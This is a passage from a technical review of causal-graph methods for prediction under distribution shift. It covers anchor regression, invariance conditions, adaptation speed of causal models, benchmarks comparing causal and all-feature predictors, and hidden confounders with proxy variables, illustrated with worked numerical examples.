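| 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 25.50 |
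| 1 (least squares) | 1/3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.56 | 11.67 |
| 9 | 1/11 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ = 9, the predictor has a lower error than the causal predictor up to an offset of about 4.5, somewhat beyond the 3 it was designed for, and a higher error after that. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a predictor optimal for a planned set of shifts never has a larger worst-case error than the causal function if the real shifts fall within that set, but can do worse if they do not.

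Increasing γ as far as possible leads to the causal predictor only if the training environments differ in the right respects. If the two hospitals had differed only in their patients' exposures, the errors of (C + S)/2 would have averaged zero in both, so no value of γ would have reduced the weight on S. The method would then give no protection against a later change to the questionnaire. According to *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026), the guarantee covers only the directions of shift that the method has learned. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) likewise find that the end point of a related method has a causal interpretation only under additional invariance conditions.

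Rare shifts cause another difficulty. In an example from Londschien, 90% of the data have shifts of size 1 in one feature, and 10% have shifts of size 3 in another. The mean squared shift is 0.9 in both directions, so covering the rare shifts requires γ = 10, which protects too much against the common ones. Londschien's variant averages μₑ² over only the worst environments. If these make up 10% of the data, γ = 1 is enough to cover the rare shifts.

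Choosing γ means guessing how unusual the new environment will be. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) applied the method and a version based on decision trees to records of 400,000 intensive-care patients from nine databases. The best settings reduced the squared error in predicting a measure of kidney function by about 1% to 3% for some databases. But choosing γ by holding out one training database at a time typically gave a value between 1 and 4, which was too low for the databases least like the others.

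### Why different graphs demand different invariances

The causal predictor relies on the target being independent of the environment given the predictor's features, as under covariate shift. When the features are effects of the target, the natural condition is that they are independent of the environment given the target, as under label shift.

Suppose 80% of patients with influenza have a cough, as do 10% of patients without it. These rates stay the same in an epidemic, so the second condition holds. But if the share of patients with influenza rises from 10% to 50%, the chance that a coughing patient has it rises from 47% to 89%, and the first condition fails. A method that required the first condition would discard the cough, even though its mechanism is stable.

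The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the average exposure in the running example is 1 higher at one site than at another, C satisfies the first condition but not the second, because average exposure still differs by 0.5 between the sites among people whose disease is equally severe. A method that required the second condition would therefore discard the cause. The two conditions can rarely hold together, since if every combination of feature and target values is possible, both hold only when the joint distribution of the two is the same in every environment.

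In a graph with both causes and effects, the answer depends on which mechanism changes. The table shows this for the running example.

| Mechanism that changes | Y independent of environment given C | Y independent of environment given C and S | S independent of environment given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disease | No | No | Yes |
| Questionnaire | Yes | No | No |

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, study a related requirement, that a prediction should stay the same if some irrelevant attribute of the input had been different. Ordinary data never show the same input with and without a change, so they derive conditions that such a predictor must satisfy in the data that do exist. The conditions depend on the graph:

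- A model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. The reviewer's opinion causes the text, and the irrelevant attribute is the film's genre. Among reviews with the same rating, predictions must be independent of genre.
- A model predicts how many readers found a product review helpful. The text causes the votes, and the irrelevant attribute is whether the review is positive. If a common cause, such as the type of product, links sentiment to votes, predictions must be independent of sentiment across all reviews.
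- The task is the same, but the link arises from the way reviews entered the dataset. If the link is purely spurious, predictions must be independent of sentiment among reviews with the same number of votes.

The direction of the arrow between text and target is not enough to choose the condition, since the last two cases share it. Veitch and colleagues enforce the conditions by penalizing differences between the distributions of predictions, and warn that the wrong penalty may discard useful information or fail to remove the unwanted dependence. For example, if horror films get lower ratings than comedies, a model forced to give both genres the same distribution of predictions has to make errors. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) adds that enforcing the wrong invariance may even increase a model's dependence on spurious features.

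*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) applies the work of Veitch and colleagues to data pooled from several sources, such as hospitals. If predictions are independent of the source among cases with the same label, the error rate is guaranteed not to depend on how the labels are divided among the sources, as long as each label's overall frequency stays the same.

But the invariant predictor does not always have the smallest worst-case error. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer reviews, and readers may find longer ones more helpful. A predictor that must be unaffected by sentiment then has to ignore length too, even if length helps predict helpfulness in every environment.

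## Experiments that vary only the amount of structure

A worst-case guarantee doesn't show how much a causal graph helps an ordinary network under ordinary shifts. Comparing published methods can't show this either, because they differ in size, training and tuning as well as in structure. Scherrer and colleagues ran an early controlled test in which all the models consisted of the same small networks and differed only in which inputs they could use or how they were trained.

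### One architecture, six models

The data come from simulated systems of 10 or 20 discrete variables. Each system has a random causal graph of one of three densities, with roughly one, two or three arrows per variable, and small random networks as mechanisms. Each intervention sets one variable to a uniformly random value. Half of each training set comes from interventions and half from the undisturbed system. The main comparisons use training sets of 100 to 2,000 samples.

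Every model has one network per variable, with a single hidden layer of 64 units. Each network predicts the distribution of its variable from the other variables, and a mask sets forbidden inputs to zero.

| Model | Inputs for each variable | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| No structure | All other variables | Undisturbed |
| No structure, with meta-learning | All other variables | Interventions |
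| True graph | Its parents | Undisturbed |
| Reversed graph | Its children | Undisturbed |
| Skeleton | Its parents and children | Undisturbed |
| Learned graph | Its parents in an estimated graph | Both |

Meta-learning here means searching for starting weights that give good predictions on a new distribution after one small update. The four models that learn only from undisturbed data give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the mask. The true and reversed graphs allow the same number of links, so any gap between those two must come from the direction of the arrows.

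The test changes one variable through an intervention absent from the training data. Each model then predicts every variable from the values of all the other variables its mask allows. The loss is the negative log probability of the true value, averaged over variables and 10 random seeds.

With little training data, the models that used the true graph had clearly lower loss than the unstructured ones. The gap was wider on sparse graphs than on dense ones, and wider with 20 variables than with 10. One would expect this if the mask helps mainly by keeping the network from fitting accidental patterns. In a sparse graph of 20 variables, an unmasked network has 19 inputs, while a network masked with the true graph has about one. The advantage shrank as the training set grew, and at 1,000 samples on sparse graphs the unstructured models had slightly lower loss on average.

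The reversed graph did worse than the true graph in every setting, so a small number of inputs is not enough by itself. On the systems with 20 variables, the skeleton had a lower average loss than even the true graph, and the lowest overall, at every density and training set size.

### Average error and the parents of a changed variable

The running example reproduces this pattern. An intervention replaces one of C, Y and S with independent noise of the same variance. Each model then predicts all three variables with the rules it learned from unlimited data without interventions. The table shows the mean squared errors.

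| Variable replaced | True graph: C | True graph: Y | True graph: S | Skeleton: C | Skeleton: Y | Skeleton: S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

The skeleton has a lower average error (1.44) than the true graph (1.67), and the reversed graph has the highest (1.80). The skeleton is better at predicting C, for which the true graph allows no inputs. It is also better at predicting Y when Y is replaced, because exposure then carries no information about Y but the questionnaire still does. It does worse when the intervention changes an effect it relies on, as when noise replaces S.

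Scherrer and colleagues found the same thing when they split the average into parts. They used sparse graphs of 20 variables and 1,000 training samples, where all the models had similar averages. The models without the true graph did better on variables with no parents and on the replaced variable. However, they sometimes failed catastrophically on the parents of the replaced variable, while the models with the true or the learned graph kept their accuracy. The logarithmic loss penalizes such failures heavily. A network that has learned to predict a cause from its effect may give the cause's true value a probability of 1%, which produces a loss of 4.6, and the loss has no upper limit.

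This failure is hard to see in the average because it is rare. The graph has one arrow per variable, so a target has about one child among the other 19 variables, and only about one intervention in 20 disturbs a child of that target. Someone who compared only averages would choose the skeleton and miss the risk of a large error.

### When the causal direction adapts faster

The models so far had to predict under a distribution shift without any new data. A causal graph might also help a model learn from a few examples of the new distribution, because the model would only have to relearn the mechanism that changed. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) tested this idea on two variables, A → B, with 10 possible values each. One model stored P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stored P(B) and P(A | B). After extensive training,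 both fitted the data equally well. Bengio and colleagues then changed P(A) and updated each model after every new example.

Across 10,000 runs, the causal model typically adapted faster. The gap was largest within the first 10 to 20 examples, and with enough data the two models performed equally well. The paper explains the difference by counting parameters. If P(B | A) has not changed and the model has already learned it, the average gradient for its parameters is zero, so only the 9 free parameters of P(A) need to change. In the reversed model, Bayes' rule changes both P(B) and P(A | B), which have 99 free parameters between them. By the same count, the causal model has hardly any advantage if P(B | A) changes instead, because that table alone has 90 free parameters.

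Bengio and colleagues proposed the reverse, using the speed of adaptation to infer the direction of an arrow. In their simulations, a model that started with equal probability on both directions assigned nearly all the probability to the right one within 500 shifts. *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations* (2022) relies on the same assumption but directly measures how much each conditional distribution changes, without the adaptation step.

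Counting parameters is not a sufficient argument, as Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*. Standard bounds for stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model one example at a time, do not depend on how many parameters have to change. After T steps, the expected remaining error is at most

(δ/c + cB²) / (2√T),

where δ is the squared distance between the old and the new optimal parameters, c sets the step size and B limits the size of the gradients. Both models start with the same error and share the same B, so what separates them is δ.

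For yes-or-no variables, δ is proportional to the sum of squared changes in log odds. In the earlier influenza example, 10% of patients have influenza, and the cough rate is 80% with influenza and 10% without it. The table compares a model that stores P(influenza) and P(cough | influenza) with one that stores P(cough) and P(influenza | cough).

| Change | Distance, causal model | Distance, reversed model |
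|---|---|---|
| Influenza becomes more common, from 10% to 50% | 4.8 | 11.6 |
| Smoke makes half of all patients cough, with or without influenza | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| A medicine leaves 1% of all patients coughing, with or without influenza | 41.5 | 15.6 |

In the epidemic, the odds of influenza rise ninefold. By Bayes' rule, they also rise ninefold both among patients who cough and among those who don't, so the reversed model needs the causal model's single correction twice, plus a change to P(cough). More generally, Le Priol and colleagues prove that if an intervention changes the cause and both variables have K values, the reversed model is at least K times as far from its new optimum as the causal model is from its own.

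Interventions on the effect can favour either model. The medicine cuts the link between influenza and coughing, so the causal model has to lower two separate cough rates to 1%. The reversed model stores the overall cough rate only once and needs fairly small corrections elsewhere. In this example, the causal model starts closer to its optimum only if the new cough rate is between about 28% and 92%. The reversed model's advantage is clearest when the cause had almost no influence before the intervention, because the causal model then has to change K nearly identical copies of the effect's distribution.

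Simulations with 20 values per variable agreed with the distances. When Le Priol and colleagues drew every probability table uniformly at random, the causal model adapted faster after interventions on the cause, and the reversed model adapted faster after interventions on the effect. The causal model's advantage was larger, so it still adapted faster on average when both kinds of intervention were weighted equally. With sparser tables, the causal model had only a slight advantage after interventions on the cause, and neither model had a consistent advantage after interventions on the effect. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, the causal model was slightly faster after interventions on the cause, and the two models were equally fast after interventions on the effect.

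*Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a third variable, a sensitive attribute such as sex, and finds that both models again adapt at the same speed if only the distribution of that attribute changes. Adaptation speed is therefore weak evidence about causal direction unless one knows what kind of intervention caused the shift.

*Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) argues that a network trained from scratch converges faster when it predicts the effect from the cause than the reverse, even without a distribution shift. This cannot hold for every system, because if two variables have equal variances and a linear relation with Gaussian noise, predicting either from the other is the same problem.

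### Updating single mechanisms in larger systems

Scherrer and colleagues repeated the adaptation test after training each of their six models on 1,000 samples. All models with a graph or a skeleton adapted considerably faster than the unstructured ones, and those with the true or learned graph were slightly faster than the rest. In this test, edge direction mattered less than having few inputs.

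The unstructured models overfitted when they had only a few new samples, sometimes after a single update. Measurements of the gradients showed that this happened because, with 1 to 10 new samples, the models made large changes to networks whose variables the intervention had not touched. In the argument of Bengio and colleagues, the gradient for these networks is zero when averaged over unlimited data, but chance patterns in a few samples can still change the weights. A network with 19 inputs can fit many more such patterns than a network with one. With 100 new samples, the unnecessary changes were much smaller.

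Meta-learning helped the unstructured model adjust to the replaced variable but did not stop it from overfitting. The causal model, which had the true graph, also overfitted after 10 updates on very few samples if all its networks were free to change.

A causal model allows a simple remedy, which is to update only the network for the mechanism that changed and freeze the others. This worked better with few samples, but someone has to know or guess which mechanism it was. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also tried a soft version, which gives the network for variable i the update weight

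wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/t) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/t),

where sᵢ is its loss on the new data and t is an adjustable temperature. Suppose three networks have losses of 3, 1 and 1. At t = 1 the first receives 79% of the weight, at t = 0.5 it receives 96%, and at t = 10 the three weights are nearly equal. The soft version did almost as well as updating the one network known to need it.

The method may do less well in other settings, because the weight depends on the size of the loss, not on how much the loss has risen. A variable with an unchanged but very noisy mechanism would also get large updates. In these simulations the replaced variable was pure noise, which made it easy to find.

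*An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models* (2026) applies the same idea to new environments where some variables are missing from the data. The method estimates all the mechanisms in the old environment, freezes those assumed to be stable, and re-estimates only the one that shifted.

Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2025), in *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, work out how much new data such reuse saves. Suppose predicting the target in a new environment takes k mechanisms, and m of them also occur somewhere in the old one. With N old and n new samples, the excess error is at most of the order of

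m · v^(c+1) / (ε²N) + (k − m) · v^(c+1) / (εn),

where v is the number of values per variable, c the largest number of parents and ε a lower bound on the probabilities. Since N is usually far larger than n, the mechanisms without a match account for almost all the error.

The matching mechanism may even have different parents. In one example, Y is X₁ − X₂ plus noise in the old environment and X₃ − X₂ plus noise in the new one. No set of features keeps the same relation to Y, so every method that looks for invariance fails. A model that has learned to subtract only has to identify which two variables to use.

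The simulations vary how much structural knowledge a method receives but use the same kind of probability table throughout. One method receives the graphs and the matches between mechanisms. Another receives neither, so it builds a predictor for every possible combination and keeps the one that does best on held-out new data. Where the mechanisms matched, the search performed as well as the informed method after about 5 new examples if those examples included the intermediate variables, and about 15 if they did not. Where the final mechanism had no match, the graph gave no advantage over learning from the new data alone, and pooling old and new data did much worse.

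In these small systems, knowing the structure saved only a handful of examples. The search becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, and a neural network trained to approximate it still had a noticeably higher loss.

### Tests under less ideal conditions

All these experiments use simulated data with the right variables given in advance and no hidden confounders. In the tests by Scherrer and colleagues, each shift also changes exactly one mechanism. This assumes the strictest form of the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, so their results measure the value of a graph if the hypothesis holds but provide no evidence that it does.

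Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the assumption that the variables are given. Their models received only images of coloured blocks, in which changing one block could change others according to a hidden causal graph. Networks with a separate module for each object and directed links between modules performed best as the systems grew. Graph networks, which treated all pairs of objects alike, beat unstructured networks when interactions were pairwise but had trouble with long causal chains. No model received the graph, and the architectures differed in more than their structure. Better predictions did not always help an agent that planned with the model.

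The closest recent counterpart to Scherrer and colleagues' test includes hidden confounding. In *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations*, Ghosh (2026) trained networks to predict a simulated environment's next state from its current state and the actions of several agents. The agents' intentions are unobserved and influence several actions at once. In some versions, the observations are also incomplete or noisy.

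Ghosh trained the same networks with four different input masks, in 1,200 runs. The first mask came from the true graph and the second from a causal discovery algorithm. The third was a corrupted copy of the second, with 30% of its entries weakened and 30% flipped. The fourth left every input open. The masks apply to whole inputs rather than to individual links, so they contain less information than a graph.

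The corrupted mask did worse than no mask in all six groups of environments. Compared with the discovered mask, it raised the median error by 14% to 48% in five of them. In the sixth, where agents navigate with incomplete observations, the median error rose by a factor of 51 according to the paper's appendix and about 18 according to its main text. The discovered mask had left 98% of the inputs open in the navigation tasks, so flipping entries there mostly cut off inputs that the network needed.

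In navigation, the true mask kept only 39% to 44% of the inputs and lowered the error relative to the discovered mask by 25% with full observations and 10% with incomplete ones. Because the discovered mask was almost fully open, these figures are close to the gain from using a correct mask instead of none. In an environment with two doors, every input matters for some output, so the true mask was the same as no mask. Its error under full observation was 4% lower than the discovered mask's, which means the network did slightly better with no mask than with the discovered one.

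The training data mattered far more than the mask. Ghosh varied how often the agents acted at random, from 1% to 99% of the time, and more random actions reduced the error against unfamiliar opponents by up to a factor of 100. Models with more accurate graphs also predicted better, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but the correlation disappeared among models trained with the same share of random actions. Random actions break the link between intentions and outcomes, which helps the discovery algorithm find the graph and separately helps the network learn how the environment responds.

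Ghosh concludes that a network without a graph matches a masked one trained on the same data, except where observations are incomplete or the layout of the environment changes. But the appendix shows that when nearly all actions are random, the masked network has about a tenth of the unmasked network's error in some environments.

Controlled tests on real data are harder to find. *CAFE* (2026) uses an approximate causal graph as a soft preference when it constructs new features for a table. On US census data, its models kept 91% to 95% of their original performance when applied to Texas or Ohio instead of California, or to 2018 instead of 2014. But the competing methods also construct features differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the graph's contribution.

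## Why models that use every feature often win on real data

Researchers can test whether causal predictors generalize under real distribution shifts without knowing the complete causal graph. They decide which columns of a table are causes of the target, train one model on those columns and another on all of them, and compare the two on a group of people absent from the training data. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, did this for 16 prediction tasks and found none where the model trained only on causal features did better.

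### Sixteen tasks and three sets of features

The tasks come mostly from surveys and hospital records, and each requires a yes-or-no prediction. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, drawing on published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the target and a reverse effect is hard to argue for. The wider set of arguably causal features also includes those that plausibly affect the target and those where the feature and target may affect each other.

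For diabetes, the causal features are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and diet are only arguably causal, because people with diabetes often change what they eat and insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. High blood pressure and past strokes count as effects.

| Task | New group in the test | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
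| High income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Diabetes | Racial groups absent from training | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | People who are overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | none listed |

For each set of features, they trained 12 to 23 kinds of model, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed for distribution shift. They tried 50 settings of each and chose among them using only their accuracy on the familiar groups, as an analyst without data from the new group would have to.

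### How large the advantage was

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the familiar and the new groups, within statistical error. Models that used the arguably causal features also beat those restricted to the causal features in every task. In seven tasks, the models restricted to the causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

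In seven tasks, moving to a new group reduced the accuracy of causal predictors significantly more than that of models that use every feature. Causal predictors lost less accuracy only in predicting death in hospital, where the causal model predicted the more common outcome for every patient.

Five tasks had features that were probably effects of the target. On their own, these features predicted no better than giving the same answer every time in the familiar groups, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new group. Yet in all five tasks, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new group. This fits the stable blanket rule, which is to keep an effect as long as its mechanism does not shift.

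Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, repeated part of the comparison, sorting the features in the same way. The table shows average accuracy in the new groups, in percent. Group DRO minimises the error in the worst training group, and V-REx penalises differences in error between groups.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
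| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

With XGBoost, the best method, using all the features instead of only the causal ones raised accuracy by 7.1 points. It also reduced the drop in accuracy between familiar and new groups from 11.3 points to 8.2. But the arguably causal features account for 6.8 of those 7.1 points, and for three of the five methods they did slightly better than the full set. These figures average over five random settings per method, so small differences mean little, but they suggest that using only the clear causes works much worse than including the arguable ones too.

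### Causal methods and discovery algorithms

Some causal methods search for invariance automatically instead of relying on features sorted by hand. Nastl and Hardt tested five of them, including invariant risk minimization, on the eight tasks with enough training groups. None improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal features.

In Reddy and colleagues' tests on new groups, after tuning, an ordinary network was right about income 81.5% of the time and invariant risk minimization 60.2%. The accuracies were 82.0% and 78.0% for food stamps, and 96.0% and 94.8% for unemployment. On each of these three tasks, invariant risk minimization had the same accuracy to two decimal places in all five runs, which suggests that it gave everyone the same answer. The comparison therefore reflects how hard the method is to train more than the value of invariance.

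Algorithms that estimate the graph from data fared no better. The PC algorithm, which tests for conditional independence, returned at least one cause of the target in only 4 of 14 tasks. A variant that allows for hidden confounders did so in 1 of 14, and invariant causal prediction, which looks for features with a stable relation to the target, in 1 of 6. Some of the returned causes are implausible. For diabetes, both independence-based algorithms returned high blood pressure, although the researchers had classed it as an effect. These two algorithms may have done poorly partly because Nastl and Hardt had to sort continuous variables into five bins before running them.

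### Could the sorting be wrong?

A few features placed in the wrong set could explain the result, so Nastl and Hardt retrained the models after removing each causal feature in turn, and after adding each remaining feature in turn to the arguably causal set. They also tested 500 random subsets of features for each of 14 tasks. These and some smaller tests required training another 468,000 models. In all but one task, no subset did significantly better in the new group than the full set.

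The exception was ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Accuracy at new schools rose when the model's inputs left out the skill the question tested, such as rounding. The skill is one of the clearest causes in the study, so this result doesn't support using only causal predictors. The mix of skills differs greatly between schools, and a plausible explanation is that models given the skill had to extrapolate to skills they had rarely seen.

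### Where the tasks depart from the theory

Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theorem behind the worst-case guarantee for causal predictors, but they question whether its premises hold in ordinary tabular data. In their own tasks, the premises fail in several ways.

The theorem requires all the direct causes of the target, but the causal set includes any feature with a clear effect, direct or indirect. For income, the four causal features are age, sex, race and place of birth. These presumably act largely through education, occupation and hours worked, which are only arguably causal because income can also influence them. If one region offers different jobs from another, the relation between age and income can change even if every job pays the same in both. The causal set in this task is therefore a poor substitute for the direct causes of income.

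Some tasks omit a direct cause from the features by design. Excess weight raises blood pressure, but the hypertension task uses weight to separate the training group from the test group and leaves it out of the features. The unemployment task does the same with education. As with the new treatment in the running example, the target's effects may then reflect a change that the recorded causes do not.

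Causal mechanisms can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California. They add that social scientists see no general reason to expect causal relations to be universal.

Finally, the theorem is about the worst possible environment, but each task has one new group that nobody chose to be difficult. In simulations with a known graph, the same researchers shifted one part of the system at a time by up to ten standard deviations of the noise. The causal features did better only when the shift was large and affected only the target's effects.

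They also offer a simple reason why using every feature might be right. If the groups contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and those proportions depend only on the features, the best classifier for one group is the best for all. This is covariate shift with respect to the full feature set. The relation between the target and all the features is already invariant, so dropping features only loses information. The argument fails if one group has a higher share of sick people among patients with identical features, because the best guess for those patients may then change.

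None of this applies to predicting the effects of interventions. High blood pressure may help a model detect diabetes in a new population, but lowering it would not cure the disease.

### A hidden confounder that shifts

Reddy and colleagues responded to these findings with an explanation based on hidden confounders. Suppose an unobserved U influences both the features X and the target Y. In environment e, the relation that a model can learn is

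Pₑ(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U) · Pₑ(U | X),

with the sum running over the values of U. The first factor is the mechanism of Y and stays the same everywhere. The second depends on how U is distributed, so the relation between X and Y can change although no rule for producing Y has. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) makes the same point about text classification, where a confounder that becomes more common can change the best predictor while the causal mechanism stays fixed.

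A regression shows how badly this can mislead. One of the simulations in *When Shift Happens* uses the equations

X = 0.3U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise.

X could be a household's pay, Y its savings and U the local cost of living. Households in expensive regions earn slightly more but save much less. U averages −2 in one training region and 2 in the other, with variance 1 within each. Both noise terms also have variance 1.

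The slope from regressing Y on X is 1 − 2 · cov(X, U)/var(X). Within either region, the covariance is 0.3 and the variance of X is 1.09, so savings rise by 0.45 for each unit of pay. Pooling the regions raises the covariance to 1.5 and the variance of X to 1.45, which changes the slope to −1.07. A model trained on the pooled data would predict that better-paid households save less, although they save more within each region. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. In a similar experiment, Reddy and colleagues found that invariant risk minimization, V-REx and Group DRO behaved much like ordinary regression.

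The table gives the mean squared error of several predictors in the training regions and in two new ones. The proxy, such as a rough local price index, measures U with added noise of variance 1.

| Predictor uses | Weight on X | Training regions | New region, average U = 0 | New region, average U = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, pooled regression | −1.07 | 14.8 | 7.2 | 37.6 |
| X, with its true causal effect | 1 | 21.0 | 5.0 | 69.0 |
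| X and the region's average X | 0.45 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| X and a proxy for U | 0.53 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| X and U itself | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A predictor that uses only the true causal effect of X has the largest error in the most expensive region because it ignores the cost of living, U. Including the proxy for U reduces the error there from 37.6 to 5.3, even though a causal predictor would exclude the proxy because it does not cause savings.

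A region's average pay is also related to its cost of living, and can be computed without knowing anyone's savings. This average works perfectly here only because every relation is linear and still holds beyond the training regions. In nonlinear simulations by Reddy and colleagues, such summaries helped, but direct proxies for the confounder helped considerably more.

### Is this what happens in the benchmark data?

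Nastl and Hardt found the best evidence for proxies by removing the non-causal features one at a time. For income, accuracy in the new region fell significantly without marital status, insurance through an employer or the survey year. For hypertension it fell without the state of residence, and for sepsis without the hospital's identity. Each of these features could plausibly stand in for something unmeasured, such as household circumstances, economic conditions or the kinds of patients a hospital treats.

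Reddy and colleagues tried to detect hidden confounding more directly, by estimating how much the distributions differ between environments in eight datasets. They found covariate shift, label shift and concept shift in all of them and took this as a sign of shifting confounders. But their estimates of concept shift can't be right, because they lie between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of the datasets, and the information that an environment gives about a yes-or-no target can't exceed 1 bit. Even correct estimates wouldn't show that confounders had shifted, because several mechanisms may have changed at once.

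Their general theorem, that models should learn relations specific to each environment, is also weaker than it looks. Its proof relies on two inequalities that can both hold only if both are equalities, which restricts the theorem to a special case. The regression example depends on neither the estimates nor the theorem. It shows that a shifting confounder can produce the pattern in the benchmarks, but not how much of the pattern such a confounder accounts for.

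### When a proxy stops helping

A proxy is only as good as its link to the hidden variable. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, study a target with one hidden cause H, one observed cause C and a proxy W:

Y = H + C + noise

W = H − C + noise

All the causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1. Without shifts in the training data, the best predictor from C alone is C, and the best predictor from both features is (3C + W)/2. Their errors after training are as follows.

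| Change in the new environment | C only | C and W |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| The average of H moves by d | 2 + d² | 1.5 + d²/4 |
| C varies more | 2 | 1.5 |
| W gains extra noise with variance d² | 2 | 1.5 + d²/4 |

The proxy becomes more valuable when the hidden cause shifts, while a shift in the observed cause makes no difference. The causal predictor does better only when the proxy itself is damaged and d exceeds about 1.41. Therefore, no fixed choice of features is best for every shift.

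A method that requires invariance can do worse than either predictor here. If the average of H varies between training environments, no set of observed features has a stable relation with Y, so the method can only predict the overall mean. When Zuo and Wang tested an invariance-based method on bike-sharing data, it did end up predicting the overall mean.

One proposed method chooses the features separately for each new environment. It trains one predictor per set of features, then learns from the training environments which signs in the unlabelled data indicate a damaged proxy. Extra noise in W, for example, raises its variance and weakens its correlation with C. The method beat fixed choices of features in simulations and two applications, though its gains on census income data were small. It needs some training environments in which the proxy fails. It also can't work when a change in the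 hidden cause and a change in the proxy affect the features in the same way but require different choices of features.

### The same contest on images

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets, each with several environments. Published comparisons had differed in their networks, their data and how they chose settings, so the paper kept all three the same for every algorithm. Carefully tuned ordinary training on the pooled data then matched the best results of methods built for new environments.

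*Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports results on Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras at different locations. Average accuracy at new locations was 53.0% for ordinary training, 50.5% for invariant risk minimization, 52.4% for Group DRO and 54.4% for Mixup, which trains on blends of images. The paper's own rerun of ordinary training reached 48.6%, so repeating one method changed the result by more than most switches between methods.

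Vuong, Vo and colleagues report in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) that methods based on invariance still did not consistently beat ordinary training under fair tuning. Combining several networks, or averaging one network's weights from different points in training, beat ordinary training by a large margin. They suggest that with only a few training environments, a penalty for variation can make a network discard information it will need later, whereas an ensemble is more likely to keep it. In 2026, Zuo and Wang wrote that invariance methods still frequently failed to outperform ordinary training.

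The choice of benchmark may be partly responsible. Zuo and Wang cite an argument by Salaudeen and colleagues that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because the shortcuts it learns still work after the benchmarks' shifts. By contrast, ordinary training fails badly on the coloured digits, where colour stops matching the label. The result also depends on how success is measured. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) presents a method based on causal graphs that was only competitive in average accuracy on real datasets but beat all its rivals in the worst environment. Accuracy in the worst environment is closer to what the theory is about, although this comparison comes from the method's own developers.

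### Real data where causes might help

Nastl and Hardt say it is up to advocates of causal methods to supply real datasets on which those methods succeed. They suggest two candidate medical datasets.

Researchers trained a model on hospital records to find pneumonia patients at low enough risk to treat at home. Patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk, but only because hospitals routinely sent them to intensive care. Sending them home would remove the treatment that had lowered their risk. A causal model could represent that change of treatment. Restricting the features to causes would not be enough, because asthma affects the risk of death and would stay in the model.

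The other concerns models that predict deaths in hospital. Researchers trained them on records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital replaced its information system in 2008, the recorded measurements changed and accuracy dropped sharply. It dropped much less when experts had first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts, so that different recordings of the same bodily quantity counted as one feature. As with the reworded questionnaire in the running example, only the way the hospital recorded patients' illnesses had changed. The experts repaired the measurements instead of dropping them, which required knowing what each column measured.

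## What missing, superfluous and reversed links do to an estimate

An analyst can often predict a target well by using every column. Estimating the effect of a treatment requires more care, because the estimate depends on which variables the analyst adjusts for, and the analyst uses the graph to choose them. A graph can omit an arrow, include an extra one or reverse one, and some of these errors harm the estimate much more than others.

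### One arrow too few and one too many

Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than including one, as Vowels and colleagues point out, because it fixes a direct effect at exactly zero. Suppose the dose of a treatment, D, and the severity of an outcome, Y, have a common cause L:

D = L + noise

Y = D + 2L + noise

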